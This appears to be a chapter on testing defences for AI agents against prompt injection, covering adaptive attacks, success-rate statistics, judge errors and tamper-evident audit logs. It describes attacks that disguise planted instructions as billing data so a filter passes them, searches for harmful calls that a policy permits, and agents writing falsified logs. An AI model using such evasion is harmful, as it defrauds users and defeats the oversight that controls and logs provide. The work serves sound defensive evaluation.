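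Choosing tasks that give the attacker some chance of success also helps. Ma and colleagues left out AgentDojo's office tasks because in 52.9% of those cases the agent completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's. Testers can also give the attacking model partial credit, for instance when its text reaches the target model or when the target model proposes the harmful call. The attacking model can then learn from partial progress before its first full success, but the final score should count only attacks that reach the goal.

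### Adapting to a filter and adapting to a rule

An attacker facing a filter can keep the same goal and change the wording. In one banking case, the user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the attacker wanted the money sent to a different account. The fixed attack addressed the assistant directly, and the filter, PIGuard, deleted nearly all of it. AutoDojo's version looked like ordinary billing details and contained no sentence that read as an explicit instruction. PIGuard passed it on unchanged, and the agent paid the attacker.

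Adaptive attacks work best when the user's request lets the content of a document determine what the agent does. With PIGuard and GPT-4o mini, they succeeded in 54.2% of cases where the request didn't specify an action, as when the user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list. When the request gave the action and all its details, the rate was 17.3%. The first group has only 24 cases, but similar gaps appeared with the other filters. A team testing a filter should therefore include open-ended requests as well as precise ones like summarizing report.txt.

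Rewording an attack doesn't help against a rule that checks only the call, because a request to delete report.txt is the same whichever sentence prompted it. In the AutoDojo table, adapting didn't help the attacker against ROPE and CaMeL, which restrict where a call's arguments may come from. It did help against DRIFT, which relies partly on a model's judgment of the text. Ma and colleagues add that ROPE and CaMeL depend on correctly written policies for their protection.

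An attacker facing a rule can either find a harmful action that the rule permits or find a route that avoids the rule. *KedgeFlow* (2026), which describes a control system for company agents, includes scripted tests of both. In one test, a deliberately permissive policy approves a harmful action, which then gets valid authority and runs because the control is enforcing an inadequate policy. Other tests try to reach the target without going through the gateway.

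A search for ways past a rule should vary the calls, not just the text. It can change the recipient, amount, order of steps, caller or route, within the powers that the claim being tested gives the attacker. The scorer has to judge the results against the owner's statement of the task, because the policy's log records a permitted harmful action as an ordinary approval.

The team should also state whether the attacker sees the reasons for denials. An attacker who sees that the recipient is not on the approved list knows to change the recipient, without having to guess which part of the call caused the denial.

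### No successes in 879 attempts

People can be adaptive attackers too. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a public contest in which participants tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorized transfers. The model chose the tool calls, and a rule-based authorization layer decided whether to allow them. Participants made 879 attempts at the highest of five levels. None succeeded, and a $5,000 prize went unclaimed.

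The policy at that level gave the agent no capabilities and a spending limit of $0. The layer had to refuse every payment, so participants could not have found a harmful payment that the policy permitted. The result shows that enforcement held when participants persuaded the model to request a transfer. But removing the payment tool would have produced the same score, and the test couldn't reveal false denials because no payment was legitimate.

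Uchibeke contrasts this result with the lowest level, where 74.6% of attempts succeeded. The policy there allowed payments to any recipient and denied only five of the 586 attempts that reached it. So the comparison is between a policy that permitted almost every payment and one that permitted none. Uchibeke, who founded the company behind the authorization layer, acknowledges that participants chose their own levels, relied mostly on persuasion and could not see the policy.

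The three middle levels are more informative because their policies allowed payments to some recipients and not others. Uchibeke (2026), in *APort Vault*, replayed 4,371 attacks from the contest on 14 models, with and without the authorization layer. The results for the middle levels were:

| | Without the layer | With the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Completed runs | 76,842 | 69,297 |
| Runs with a successful payment | 28,521 | 25,370 |
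| Runs with a payment to a forbidden recipient | 140 | 0 |

Here the layer reached zero while denying only 187 of the 25,640 transfer calls it received, 148 of them because of the recipient. But the threat was smaller than the number of runs suggests, because the 140 bad payments came from only 24 of the 790 contest sessions at these levels, and 67 of them came from a single session.

The test also leaves out harm from actions the rules allow. All the requests came from attacks, and Uchibeke did not judge whether payments to approved recipients were justified. An attack that invented a reason to pay an approved recipient would not appear in the table. Uchibeke also notes in the earlier paper that the layer checked each call separately, so several small transfers could together exceed the owner's intended limit.

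### Keeping an adaptive test repeatable

Anyone can replay saved attacks against another model or a new version of the policy and compare the results, but the attacks no longer adapt. In the multi-message replays, the attacker's messages came in their original order, whatever the new model replied.

Saved attacks also transfer poorly between models. At the middle levels, no attack led to a forbidden payment on more than five of the 14 models. A new model that resists all the saved attacks may still fail against an attacker who has studied it.

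A team can make the search itself repeatable, at least in its procedure, with the following steps:

1. Before the search starts, divide the user tasks and documents into a development set and a held-out set. The attacker may use only the development set.
2. Fix the budget as a number of submissions to the control, and use the same number for every control in the comparison. Pin the attacking model and record its instructions and starting attacks.
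3. Save every attempt, including failures, with the feedback that the attacker received and the control's decision.
4. When the budget runs out, freeze the best attacks and run them on the held-out set. Run the fixed attacks on the same cases.
5. When the control changes, replay the saved attacks first, then start a new search with the same budget.

The held-out set is needed because the best score from several attempts is partly luck. Suppose an attacker tries six texts on 10 tasks, and each text has a 20% chance of succeeding on each task. More likely than not, at least one text will succeed on four or more tasks, an apparent success rate of at least 40%. Running that text on new tasks gives a fairer estimate. AutoDojo appears to choose and score its texts on the same tasks. That suits its purpose of showing what an attacker can achieve, but the success rates may be lower on other tasks.

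The held-out cases should also stay hidden from whoever maintains the control. Once a vendor has used them to repair a filter, they belong to the development set, and the next test needs new ones.

When testing a rule, the main thing to save is any harmful call the policy permitted, so that others can replay it. The rest of the transcript is also worth keeping because it shows which calls the attacker tried and which parts of the policy the search never reached.

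## Counting the results

People who commission these tests often want a single number, and the attack success rate is the obvious candidate. It is the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal. But it does not show what stopped the other attacks, and it leaves out the legitimate work that the controls refused. A team should report at least these counts:

- planned runs, and runs in which the attack reached each control
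- out-of-scope requests, and how many the policy denied, held or allowed
- harmful executions, grouped by severity
- legitimate requests that the controls refused or held
- the share of seeded faults that the tests noticed

### When two rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. Conceptual coherence requires the two rates to estimate quantities that make sense to compare, and measurement validity requires each rate to measure its quantity accurately. The paper's examples are jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply with a harmful request, but the conditions apply equally to attacks on a gateway or a policy.

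One of their examples fails the first condition. Earlier researchers had reported that, against the same Llama 2 model, a jailbreak called Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of harmful prompts and an older one, GCG, on 31%. For GCG they generated one response per prompt. For Generation Exploitation they sampled 392 responses per prompt, let a scoring model pick the most promising one, and counted the prompt as a success if that response was harmful. If a single response has a 1% chance of being harmful, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will be. The two rates therefore can't show which method is better.

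Chouldechova and colleagues also sent harmful prompts without a jailbreak to a smaller Llama 2 model, 50 times each at a high temperature. The model gave at least one harmful response to 83% of the prompts. In another study, the best of 17 jailbreaks had scored 88% on the same model, with a different judge and also with about 50 tries. A test that keeps the best of several attack texts likewise has more chances to succeed than a test that sends only one.

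The second condition fails when the test items don't match what the test is supposed to measure. One set of 160 "harmful" prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found only one prompt among the set's ten on political activities where complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy.

### Which runs to divide by

In *MCP Pitfall Lab*, Hao and Tan (2026) attempted 2,592 attacks on agents that use MCP tools. They excluded 13 runs that ended in errors and reported that 31.9% of the remaining 2,579 succeeded. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026), which describes an authorization layer called SARA, keeps runs with errors in the denominator and counts them as successful attacks if the harm happened before the error.

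Only 13 of Hao and Tan's runs had errors, so how they are counted hardly affects the result. The attack success rate stays between 31.7% and 32.3% whether all 13 count as failed attacks or all 13 count as successful ones. The choice of which runs to include matters much more in Hagverdiyev's small AgentDojo experiment, where 11 of the 24 attacked runs with the broad token (46%) ended in a successful attack. The planted text reached the model in only 15 of those 24 runs, and if all 11 successes came from those 15, the rate among exposed runs was 73%.

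Leaving out runs that end in errors hides any harm that happened before a crash, while keeping them makes a control that often crashes look safer. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) also reports attack success for only the runs in which the agent completed the user's task. This excludes agents that fail at everything, but also attacks that succeeded by derailing the task. If the team publishes the count at each stage, readers can calculate whichever rate they need.

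The team also has to state what it is counting. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported a response more harmful than a standard refusal for 4 of 328 prompts. The testers had sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all. If one bad response was enough to flag a prompt, the rate per response could be from 0.24% to 1.2%.

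Even a rate of 0% should be reported with its count, because one success in 400 runs rounds to 0%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported 0% without a denominator or a rounding rule does not establish that there were no successes.

### An upper bound after zero failures

Suppose a control stops all n attacks in a test. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If that rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives a one-sided 95% upper bound:

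```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)
```

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 15.3% | The scripted attacks in Liu's benchmark |
| 128 | 2.3% | Hagverdiyev's scenarios |
| 1,280 | 0.23% | The same scenarios, ten runs each |

A control whose true failure rate is above the bound would pass every trial less than 5% of the time. For larger tests, 3/n is a good approximation of the bound. Testers can also use the formula to plan the size of a test. Getting the bound below 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, and getting it below 0.1% takes 2,995.

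Ranking two controls takes far more trials than bounding the failure rate of one. Kaur calculates that a test needs about 3,679 trials for each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. So when two policies each stop every attack in 128 scenarios, the tie gives very little evidence about which is better.

The n in the formula must include only trials that tested the control. *Silent Success* (2026) describes a software release check that passed because it examined nothing and so found no violations.

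### Ten repeats of 128 scenarios

The bound of 0.23% would require 1,280 independent trials. Hagverdiyev's repeats show how much a model's behaviour varies within a scenario, but they don't add scenarios.

Suppose a policy always mishandles 2% of all possible scenarios. A test of 128 randomly chosen scenarios has about a 7.5% chance of including none of them. Running each scenario ten times doesn't change that chance, because the repeat runs add no new scenarios.

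In Hagverdiyev's tests with the broad token, Gemma 3 4B caused a harmful execution in 35.5% of its 1,280 decisions. Treating those decisions as independent would give a 95% confidence interval of about 33% to 38%. Hagverdiyev instead resampled whole scenarios, keeping each one's repeats together, and got an interval of 27.3% to 43.8%. About 128 independent decisions would have given an interval just as wide, so running each scenario ten times estimated the rate on new scenarios little more precisely than running it once.

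Statisticians express this loss as a design effect:

```
design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ
effective sample size = n / design effect
```

Here m is the number of runs per scenario, and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ten runs per scenario and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 1,280 runs give about as much information as 674 independent runs. With ρ = 1, they give only as much as 128 would. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of chatbot answers, 2,400 answers to 120 prompts gave about as much information as 407 independent answers.

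When no run fails, the team can't estimate ρ from the results because every outcome is the same. Resampling gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which Hagverdiyev warns does not mean certainty about new tasks. The safe choice is to count scenarios and report 2.3%.

Even that may be too optimistic, because the scenarios can resemble one another. Hagverdiyev wrote eight scenarios for each of 16 combinations of tool and attack goal. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) measured this effect on a mathematics test whose questions came from templates. As more questions came from the same template, the proportion of ordinary 95% intervals containing the true score fell from 99% to 54%.

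### Attacks outside the sample

All these bounds apply to new attacks drawn in the same way as the test attacks. Liu's 18 attacks and Hagverdiyev's 128 scenarios are not random samples of what attackers do, so the 15.3% and 2.3% bounds apply only to hypothetical further cases like them.

Running more trials does not help if the test leaves out the inputs that cause failures. Suppose every file name in a test uses the Latin alphabet, and the policy misreads paths in Cyrillic. The team could run a million tests without a failure, and an attacker who used a Cyrillic path would still succeed every time. Kaur argues more generally that harm can be concentrated in inputs that the test almost never samples but that are common in use, so a test with no failures places no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment unless something links the test population to the deployment population. A report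 should therefore describe the tested population next to the bound, for example "no failures in 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments".

Adaptive attackers also complicate the count, because each of their attempts depends on the ones before it. Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred probes. If the 879 failed attempts at the top level of Uchibeke's contest were independent, they would give an upper bound of 0.34% on the success rate, but participants could learn from their own failures.

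How strongly a failed campaign suggests that a system is acceptable depends on how well the campaign distinguishes weak controls from strong ones. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign breaks an unacceptably weak system 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. The acceptable system is therefore nine times as likely to withstand the campaign (0.9/0.1), so a failure cuts the odds that the system is weak by a factor of nine. If the campaign would break the acceptable system 85% of the time, a failure cuts those odds by a factor of only 1.5 (0.15/0.1). Estimating how often a campaign breaks weak systems requires a target with a known weakness.

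### Success over several attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

```
1 − (1 − p)^k
```

An attack that works 2% of the time has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts, a 64% chance in 50 and an 87% chance in 100, assuming that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed.

The success rate for a single attempt often doesn't predict the rate over many attempts, because some cases are much easier to attack than others. Suppose each attempt to attack one agent has a 2% chance of success in every task, while attacks on another agent always work in 2% of tasks and never in the rest. Both agents have a single-attempt attack success rate of 2%, but after 100 attempts per task, at least one attack has succeeded in about 87% of the first agent's tasks and still only 2% of the second's.

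*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models these differences in jailbreak tests by giving each harmful request its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution. In this statistical model, the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts falls roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where α depends on the attack, the target model and the judge. If α is 0.4, making ten times as many attempts reduces the unbroken share by about 60%. Using 100 attempts per request, the method predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline.

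The ranking of attacks can also reverse as the number of attempts grows. Against GPT-4.1 mini, one attack did worse than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A team should therefore set k to the number of attempts an attacker could make and, where possible, run that many on each case.

The formula applies when the model makes a fresh choice each time. It is no use when a rule-based policy receives the same call again, because the policy will give the same answer. It will also underestimate an attacker who learns from each failure.

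### Two layers in a row

Suppose the content filter misses 10% of planted instructions and the policy allows 5% of the harmful requests they would cause. The share of attacks that get through both layers is the product of these rates, 0.5%, only if the two failures are independent.

In a simplified example with 1,000 attacks, the model follows every instruction it reads, the filter misses 100 attacks, and the policy would allow the requests from 50 of the 1,000. If the failures are independent, about 5 attacks get past both, a success rate of 0.5%. But instructions that get past a filter tend to look like an ordinary part of the task, and the calls they lead to may look ordinary too. If the filter misses 40 of the 50 attacks that the policy allows, 4% of attacks succeed, eight times the rate under independence. At worst, the filter misses all 50, and 5% succeed, the same rate as with the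 policy alone.

The right calculation multiplies the filter's miss rate by the policy's failure rate on the attacks the filter missed. To measure the second rate, the team can run the attacks through the filter first, then test the policy only on the requests produced by the attacks that get through.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* claims that an attack on its Kubernetes design must defeat "three independent enforcement points", but it reports no measured rates. In its example, an attacker tries to get an agent to shut down a payment service by reducing the number of running copies to zero. Rules at the gateway and the API server both forbid this. A request to leave one copy running would break neither rule, though it might take the service down just as effectively by overloading it. In production the gateway would hold that request for a person to approve, and that person would be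 the only remaining check. Repeating a rule at two layers protects against a bypass or misconfiguration of either layer, but not against a mistake in the rule itself.

### False denials at realistic volumes

Hagverdiyev's scoped policies refused none of the 2,463 permitted requests. If the requests are treated as independent trials, the upper bound on the false denial rate is 0.12%. At that rate, a company whose agents make 100,000 legitimate calls a day would see about 120 of them wrongly refused. The requests came from at most 128 scenarios, so the real uncertainty is larger.

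Users notice interrupted tasks more than refused calls, and longer tasks include more calls that a policy could wrongly refuse. If a policy wrongly refuses 0.5% of calls and the errors are independent, it will interrupt 9.5% of tasks that need 20 calls. In the benchmark for PAuth, the task-based authorization system in *Beyond OAuth*, 44 of 100 tasks needed at least three calls and 26 needed at least five. A team should report false denials per call and per task, and calculate both at the owner's traffic volume.

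### Severity

In a single count of harmful executions, a renamed draft counts as much as a deleted archive. The usual remedy is to give each kind of harm a weight and add up the weighted counts, but the ranking of policies can then depend on the weights. Suppose one policy lets through ten minor actions and another lets through one severe action. The second policy looks better if a severe action counts as five minor ones, but worse if it counts as twenty.

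Hao and Tan show how much a weighted score can differ from what happens in use. They score each tool server by multiplying its exposure by the share of that exposure that no control covers. Exposure is the sum of the server's risky features, with weights set by hand. When they hardened a server that handles documents, its score fell from 15.75 to 5.40, but the success rate of live attacks on it rose from 8.3% to 25.0% in a small test. The rise may be due to chance, but the score did not reflect it, and Hao and Tan rightly treat the live runs as the better evidence.

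Results are clearer when the testers and the owner agree on a few severity classes before the test and the report gives a count for each. *SOCpilot* (2026), which tests language models on security incidents, reports the number of "hard" rule violations per run separately from the overall violation rate.

Severity should also affect how much testing the owner demands. In one of Kaur's examples, a regulator considers wrongly approving a system 100 times as bad as delaying it unnecessarily, and initially thinks the system is equally likely to have a given harm rate or half that rate. The regulator then needs 915 trials without harm to approve the system if the higher rate is 1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

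### Judges that make mistakes

Where a ledger or the stored state can settle whether an attack succeeded, the team should use that. Some questions need a reader, such as whether the user got a useful summary after a denial, and teams often give this job to a language model. If the judge recognizes a share TPR of real successes and wrongly flags a share FPR of failures, the rate it reports will on average be

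```
reported rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)
```

Chouldechova and colleagues consider two systems that attackers each break 50% of the time. The judge classifies 80% of each system's outputs correctly but makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, so the measured success rate is 46% for one and 60% for the other. A similar problem occurred in practice in an earlier jailbreak study, where two judges often misclassified a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made that mistake with other models.

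False positives matter most when real successes are rare. If attacks succeed 0.5% of the time and the judge catches 90% of successes but also flags 2% of failures, the measured success rate will be 2.4%, about five times the true rate. The team can correct this by solving the formula for the true rate, provided it knows both error rates. But when successes are rare, a small error in the false positive rate can make the corrected rate very inaccurate, so it is safer for a person to check every flagged run and a sample of the others.

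Agreement between repeated judgments is weaker evidence of accuracy. In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), a model labelled 21 runs twice and gave the same label both times for 86% to 100% of them, depending on the question. That shows consistency, but a judge can make the same mistake twice. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) treats repeated verdicts on one item as correlated, so five verdicts from the same judge provide less information than five independent ones. Error rates should be estimated from human labels, separately for each control in the comparison.

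### Held calls reported as blocked

*Beyond OAuth* counts a call as "blocked" if it opens a permission dialog, so whether PAuth's 634 adversarial calls run depends on the user. If users approved 10% of them by mistake, about 63 would run.

Dialogs also opened in 29 of the 100 legitimate tasks as originally worded. If one task in a thousand contains an attack, users would see dialogs in about 290 legitimate tasks for every attack. The paper argues that people who have to confirm every call end up switching on automatic approval. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to spell out every detail, the legitimate ones opened no dialogs, but the system then relies on users to check the full task text before they submit it.

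For each held call, the team should record whether the person approved it, declined it or never answered. If no person took part in the test, the team can give two totals, one assuming users decline every held call and one assuming they approve every one.

### A results table for report.txt

The figures in this example are invented. The team made 200 doctored versions of report.txt and ran the agent five times on each. They also ran the agent on 400 different legitimate tasks without an attack. The policy denies deletions and holds requests to move a file until the user answers.

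The one harmful execution amounts to 0.1% of planned runs, or 1.7% of out-of-scope requests. It is enough to refute the claim that the file service only performs reads. If the team had counted held calls as blocked, it would have reported that the policy blocked all 60 requests.

The repeats also show that the formula for several attempts can overestimate how often an attack succeeds when the attempts aren't independent. The model made an out-of-scope request in 40% of exposed runs. If the runs were independent, about 92% of the documents that got past the filter should have produced at least one such request within five runs, but only 60% did.

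| Measure (invented figures) | Result | Remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Planned attack runs | 1,000 | 200 documents, five runs each |
| Runs that failed before the filter | 20 | 4 documents; inconclusive for both controls |
| Documents that the filter missed | 30 of 196 (15%) | 95% interval 11% to 21%, counting documents |
| Runs in which the model read the planted text | 150 | Five for each missed document |
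| Runs with an out-of-scope request | 60 of 150 (40%) | The other 90 are inconclusive for the policy |
| Documents with such a request in at least one run | 18 of 30 (60%) | |
| Requests denied | 54 of 60 | |
| Requests held for approval | 6 of 60 | The user declined 5 and approved 1 |
| Requests allowed without approval | 0 of 60 | Upper bound 15.3%, counting 18 documents |
| Harmful executions | 1 | Severe: 0. Minor: 1, a file moved to another folder |
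| The same 60 requests with the policy off | 52 executed | The other 8 would have failed anyway |
| Useful summary after a denial | 45 of 54 | Verdicts of a model; a person read 20 and disagreed with 2 |
| Clean documents that the filter altered | 8 of 400 (2%) | |
| Legitimate calls refused by the policy | 3 of 1,150 (0.26%) | About 130 a day at the owner's 50,000 calls |
| Legitimate calls held for approval | 23 of 1,150 (2%) | About 1,000 a day at the same volume |
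| Legitimate tasks completed | 372 of 400 (93%) | 380 of 400 (95%) with both controls off |
| Seeded faults noticed by the scripted tests | 11 of 12 | The missed fault ignored capital letters in a path |

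## Keeping evidence an auditor can check

If a team reports that the policy denied 54 of 60 out-of-scope requests, an auditor who wasn't there should be able to pick any of the 54 and see from the records which rules applied, what the agent requested, what decision the policy returned and what happened to the file. Where any of this is missing, the auditor has to take the team's word for it.

The team has to define the claim it wants checked before anyone opens a log. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, adapts a rule from professional auditing that a claim is ready for checking only when it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed, who writes each record, and how to decide whether the claim is supported, contradicted or undecidable. It has to specify who writes each record because anyone who writes a record, or can change it,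 can also make it wrong.

### One record for report.txt

The record below uses invented values. It describes a run in which the content filter missed the planted sentence and the model issued a request to delete the file.

| Field | Entry | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | While the task is to summarize report.txt, the file service carries out no request from the assistant except reading that file | Owner and testers, before the test |
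| Protocol | Version 3, with its hash and a timestamp from the day before the first run | Testers |
| Run | Number 412: document 83, second repetition, with its seed | Test program |
| Versions | Hashes of the model file, agent software, gateway, policy, grants and tool descriptions | Test program |
| State before | File store 7d1e…, containing report.txt | Test program |
| Text the model received | The full report, with the planted sentence | Recorder between gateway and model |
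| Exact request | delete_file, path "report.txt", from the assistant acting for user 1, at 10:14:07 | Recorder in front of the enforcement point |
| Policy decision | Deny, because no grant covers this action, at 10:14:05 | Decision point |
| Observed effect | No deletion in the ledger | File service |
| State after | File store 7d1e…, unchanged | Test program, reading the storage directly |
| Same request with the policy off | File deleted | File service |
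| Score | Prevented | Scoring program, with its hash |
| Policy's own log | Inadequate: it gives the caller only as "agent" | Scoring program |
| Exceptions | The decision point's clock ran two seconds slow, so the testers matched entries by request number | Testers |
| Redactions | Access token replaced by a label | Test program |
| Conclusion | The claim survives this run on the file tool's route. The log entry is a separate finding | Testers, checked by a second person |

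The recorded request has to include its arguments. Zhao points out that a draft internet standard for agent identity lists seven minimum fields for audit logs, which include the requested action but not details such as an email's recipient. If the record contained only "deletion denied", the auditor couldn't tell which file the assistant had tried to delete.

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites compliance guidance that recommends recording each event when it happens instead of reconstructing the record after the work is finished.

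The team should also keep the raw files behind the record. Hagverdiyev's archive contains the models' raw decisions, hashes of the states and results, the prompts, and the policy and analysis code. It also keeps invalid runs and abandoned pilots, clearly separated from the reported results.

### Recomputing the score

A second party can then recompute the results without relying on the team's totals:

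1. Compare the hashes of the protocol, software and records with the list the team fixed beforehand.
2. Check that every planned run has a record, including runs that crashed.
3. Work out each outcome again from the request, the decision, the ledger and the two states.
4. Add up the outcomes and compare the totals with the report.

Liu wrote a validator, a program that recomputes the scores and rejects results with a missing configuration, a mismatched hash, a broken link to the evidence, or an effect that contradicts the score. For the live-model tests, it also audits a list in which the test program recorded each request before sending it. If someone later removes a result, the list still includes the request.

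Because the validator can itself be faulty, Liu planted edits in saved results from one experiment and confirmed that the validator detected them. For report.txt, a team could change a denial to an approval, delete a run, swap the final states of two runs or alter a total. After some of these edits, the team should recompute the hashes so that they match the edited files. Otherwise the hash check will detect every edit, and the team won't learn whether the rest of the validator works. The validator should also pass an unedited copy.

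A validator should also report what it can't verify. In Liu's replay of recorded sessions, some saved states contained clock readings that changed between runs. Because of this, the checking program could not confirm the state for 86 allowed calls, and Liu did not count those calls as matches.

Outsiders can check less than Liu can because the published files leave out the contents of requests and the event logs. The files do contain the scores, case identifiers and hashes for the scripted tests, so a reader can verify the arithmetic but can't rescore the runs from the beginning.

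### What hashes, signatures and timestamps prove

| Mechanism | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | This file is the same as the one somebody hashed earlier | Whether the file was true; whether somebody replaced both file and hash |
| Signature | The holder of a private key signed exactly this content | Whether the holder told the truth or had lost control of the key |
| Trusted timestamp | The content existed by a certain time, according to an outside service | Whether other versions also existed |
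| Append-only log with a hash chain | Nobody has changed an old entry without recomputing those after it | Whether somebody rebuilt the whole chain or never wrote an entry |

An append-only log accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. A hash chain makes changes detectable by including the previous entry's hash in each new one. *aiAuthZ* computes it roughly like this:

```
hash of entry n = H(hash of entry n−1, n, content of entry n)
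```

A program checks the hash chain by starting from a fixed first value and recomputing every hash. The program in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports how many entries it checked and where it found the first mismatch.

*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a hash chain that also uses a secret key, so nobody can compute a valid entry without the key. The test applied five kinds of edit to ten-entry logs, 100 times each: changing a field, deleting the middle entry, swapping the first two entries, replacing a hash with random characters, and forging the first entry and patching the second to match. The check caught all 500 edits, but it applies the same rule every time, so the result is closer to five successes than to 500. The test also assumed that the attacker didn't have the key, and none of the edits removed entries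 from the end. A chain shortened that way can still pass the check unless somebody else knows how long it should be.

An administrator who rewrites the entire log can produce a valid hash chain. The remedy is to regularly give the latest hash, which *aiAuthZ* provides for this purpose, to someone outside the operator's control. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the same point about any append-only log that the operator runs, and adds that even an outside copy of the hash proves only that a record existed and hasn't changed.

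None of these mechanisms reveals an event that nobody recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a logging system for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. A team could run its whole test three times and publish the best attempt, and every hash and signature would still verify. A timestamped list of planned runs would show whether any of those runs were missing, but it would not reveal an earlier test that the team never mentioned.

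A score can be wrong even if its hash matches. Hagverdiyev found that AgentDojo's scoring code for one banking attack could count a transfer to the attacker as a success without checking whether the agent had also disclosed a service's name, as the attack required. Hagverdiyev kept the benchmark's score but reported the transfer and the disclosure separately. To find such a fault, an auditor has to read the scoring rule and compare some of the scores with what happened in the runs.

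### A second writer

Omissions are easier to find when two independent parties record the same events. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave aider, a coding agent, a hash chain over its own record and made it write false records. In 14 runs aider left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs, so a valid chain doesn't show that a single writer's record is complete or true.

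The researchers also kept a ledger, outside the agent's software, of the traffic with the model, the processes started and the files changed. A program compared this ledger with the agent's record, looking for events missing from the record and for entries with no matching event. It found all 28 falsehoods. In a later test with rules fixed beforehand, it found 64 of 66 altered records and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered ones.

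Reading records carefully was an unreliable way to detect alterations. In an earlier set of 115 altered records, one model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered records.

Records can be incomplete even when no one has tampered with them. In 19 of 28 runs, the unmodified coding agent SWE-agent refused tool calls the model had made and recorded neither the calls nor its refusal.

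The comparison has gaps too. When a model that knew the checking rules tried to add false entries, 35 got through by repeating genuine sentences. After a one-line fix, all 50 further attempts failed. The ledger of model traffic also misses the last tool output of a run, because the agent never sends it back to the model. And the comparison is reliable only if the operator is honest or someone else holds a copy of the traffic. In this study the model provider held one, and its copies of all 708 calls in one set of runs matched the ledger exactly.

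For report.txt, an auditor can compare the policy's log with the file service's ledger. If the ledger shows a deletion but the log has no decision for it, that suggests the call bypassed the enforcement point. If the log shows an approval but the ledger has no matching entry, the call may have failed or a record may be missing.

Zhao proves a related result under a simple model of who can write what. If somebody could add a violation without changing any independent record, no sound rule can return "supported", because the records would look the same whether the claim was true or false. One authenticated violation is enough to contradict the claim. If the violation is a missing grant, the log of grants must also be complete for the relevant period.

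### Testing the control's own log

The owner will rely on the policy's log after a real incident, when there are no testers with a separate ledger, so the log needs its own tests. Liu scored the log separately from the effects. For a decision about a resource, an adequate record had to identify the caller, the operation, the resource, the decision and the reason, and had to belong to the current attempt. If the gateway rejected a message before it identified the caller, the record had to show that.

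| Configuration | Attacks prevented (of 18) | Attack attempts adequately recorded (of 18) | Legitimate workflows adequately recorded (of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No execution checks | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Connection controls, prompts approved | 7 | 14 | 19 |
| Connection controls, prompts declined | 14 | 13 | 19 |
| HCP | 18 | 18 | 21 |
| Gateway and access list | 18 | 18 | 25 |

The two attack columns measure different things. When prompts were approved, the connection controls adequately recorded 14 attempts, at least eight of which succeeded. When a handle had been revoked, the controls withheld the content but didn't adequately record the attempt.

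HCP, Liu's own runtime, adequately recorded every attack attempt but only 21 of the 25 legitimate workflows, because some ordinary successful exchanges produced no detailed record. The missing records could matter to an auditor who wants to know why the system allowed something. HCP keeps its log in memory, and Liu doesn't claim that the log is durable or tamper-evident.

Testers can reuse the scripted requests to check the log. After each request, they check that the log has a new entry with the correct caller, file and reason. Sending an allowed request and a denied one at the same time shows whether the log mixes them up. Testers should also make the log's storage unavailable and see whether the policy stops approving calls or keeps approving them without a record. The owner has to decide which is acceptable.

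Entries about human approval need particular care because a logged confirmation may not be the approval that policy requires. In an example Zhao constructed, an agent's chat window logs a user's confirmation before the agent sends an email. The company's policy requires a grant from a separate authorization server, which has none for this email. The confirmation is evidence only that somebody or something triggered an event under the user's account.

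### Rebuilding runs with AGATE

Another way to test the evidence is to reconstruct a run from it. In *AGATE*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built a gate that checks tool calls and stores the grounds for each decision, including the rule and the authorization it relied on. While the agent works, AGATE also builds a graph that connects inputs, actions and effects. Afterwards, a program replays the stored events in order, rebuilds the graph and compares the two versions' hashes.

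The main experiment covered 252 runs of 63 scenarios on two agent platforms. The rebuilt graph matched the original for all 63 scenarios on both platforms. This is good evidence that the reconstruction is consistent, but weak evidence that the records are complete, because both graphs use what AGATE observed. If AGATE failed to observe a deletion, it would be missing from both graphs and they would still match.

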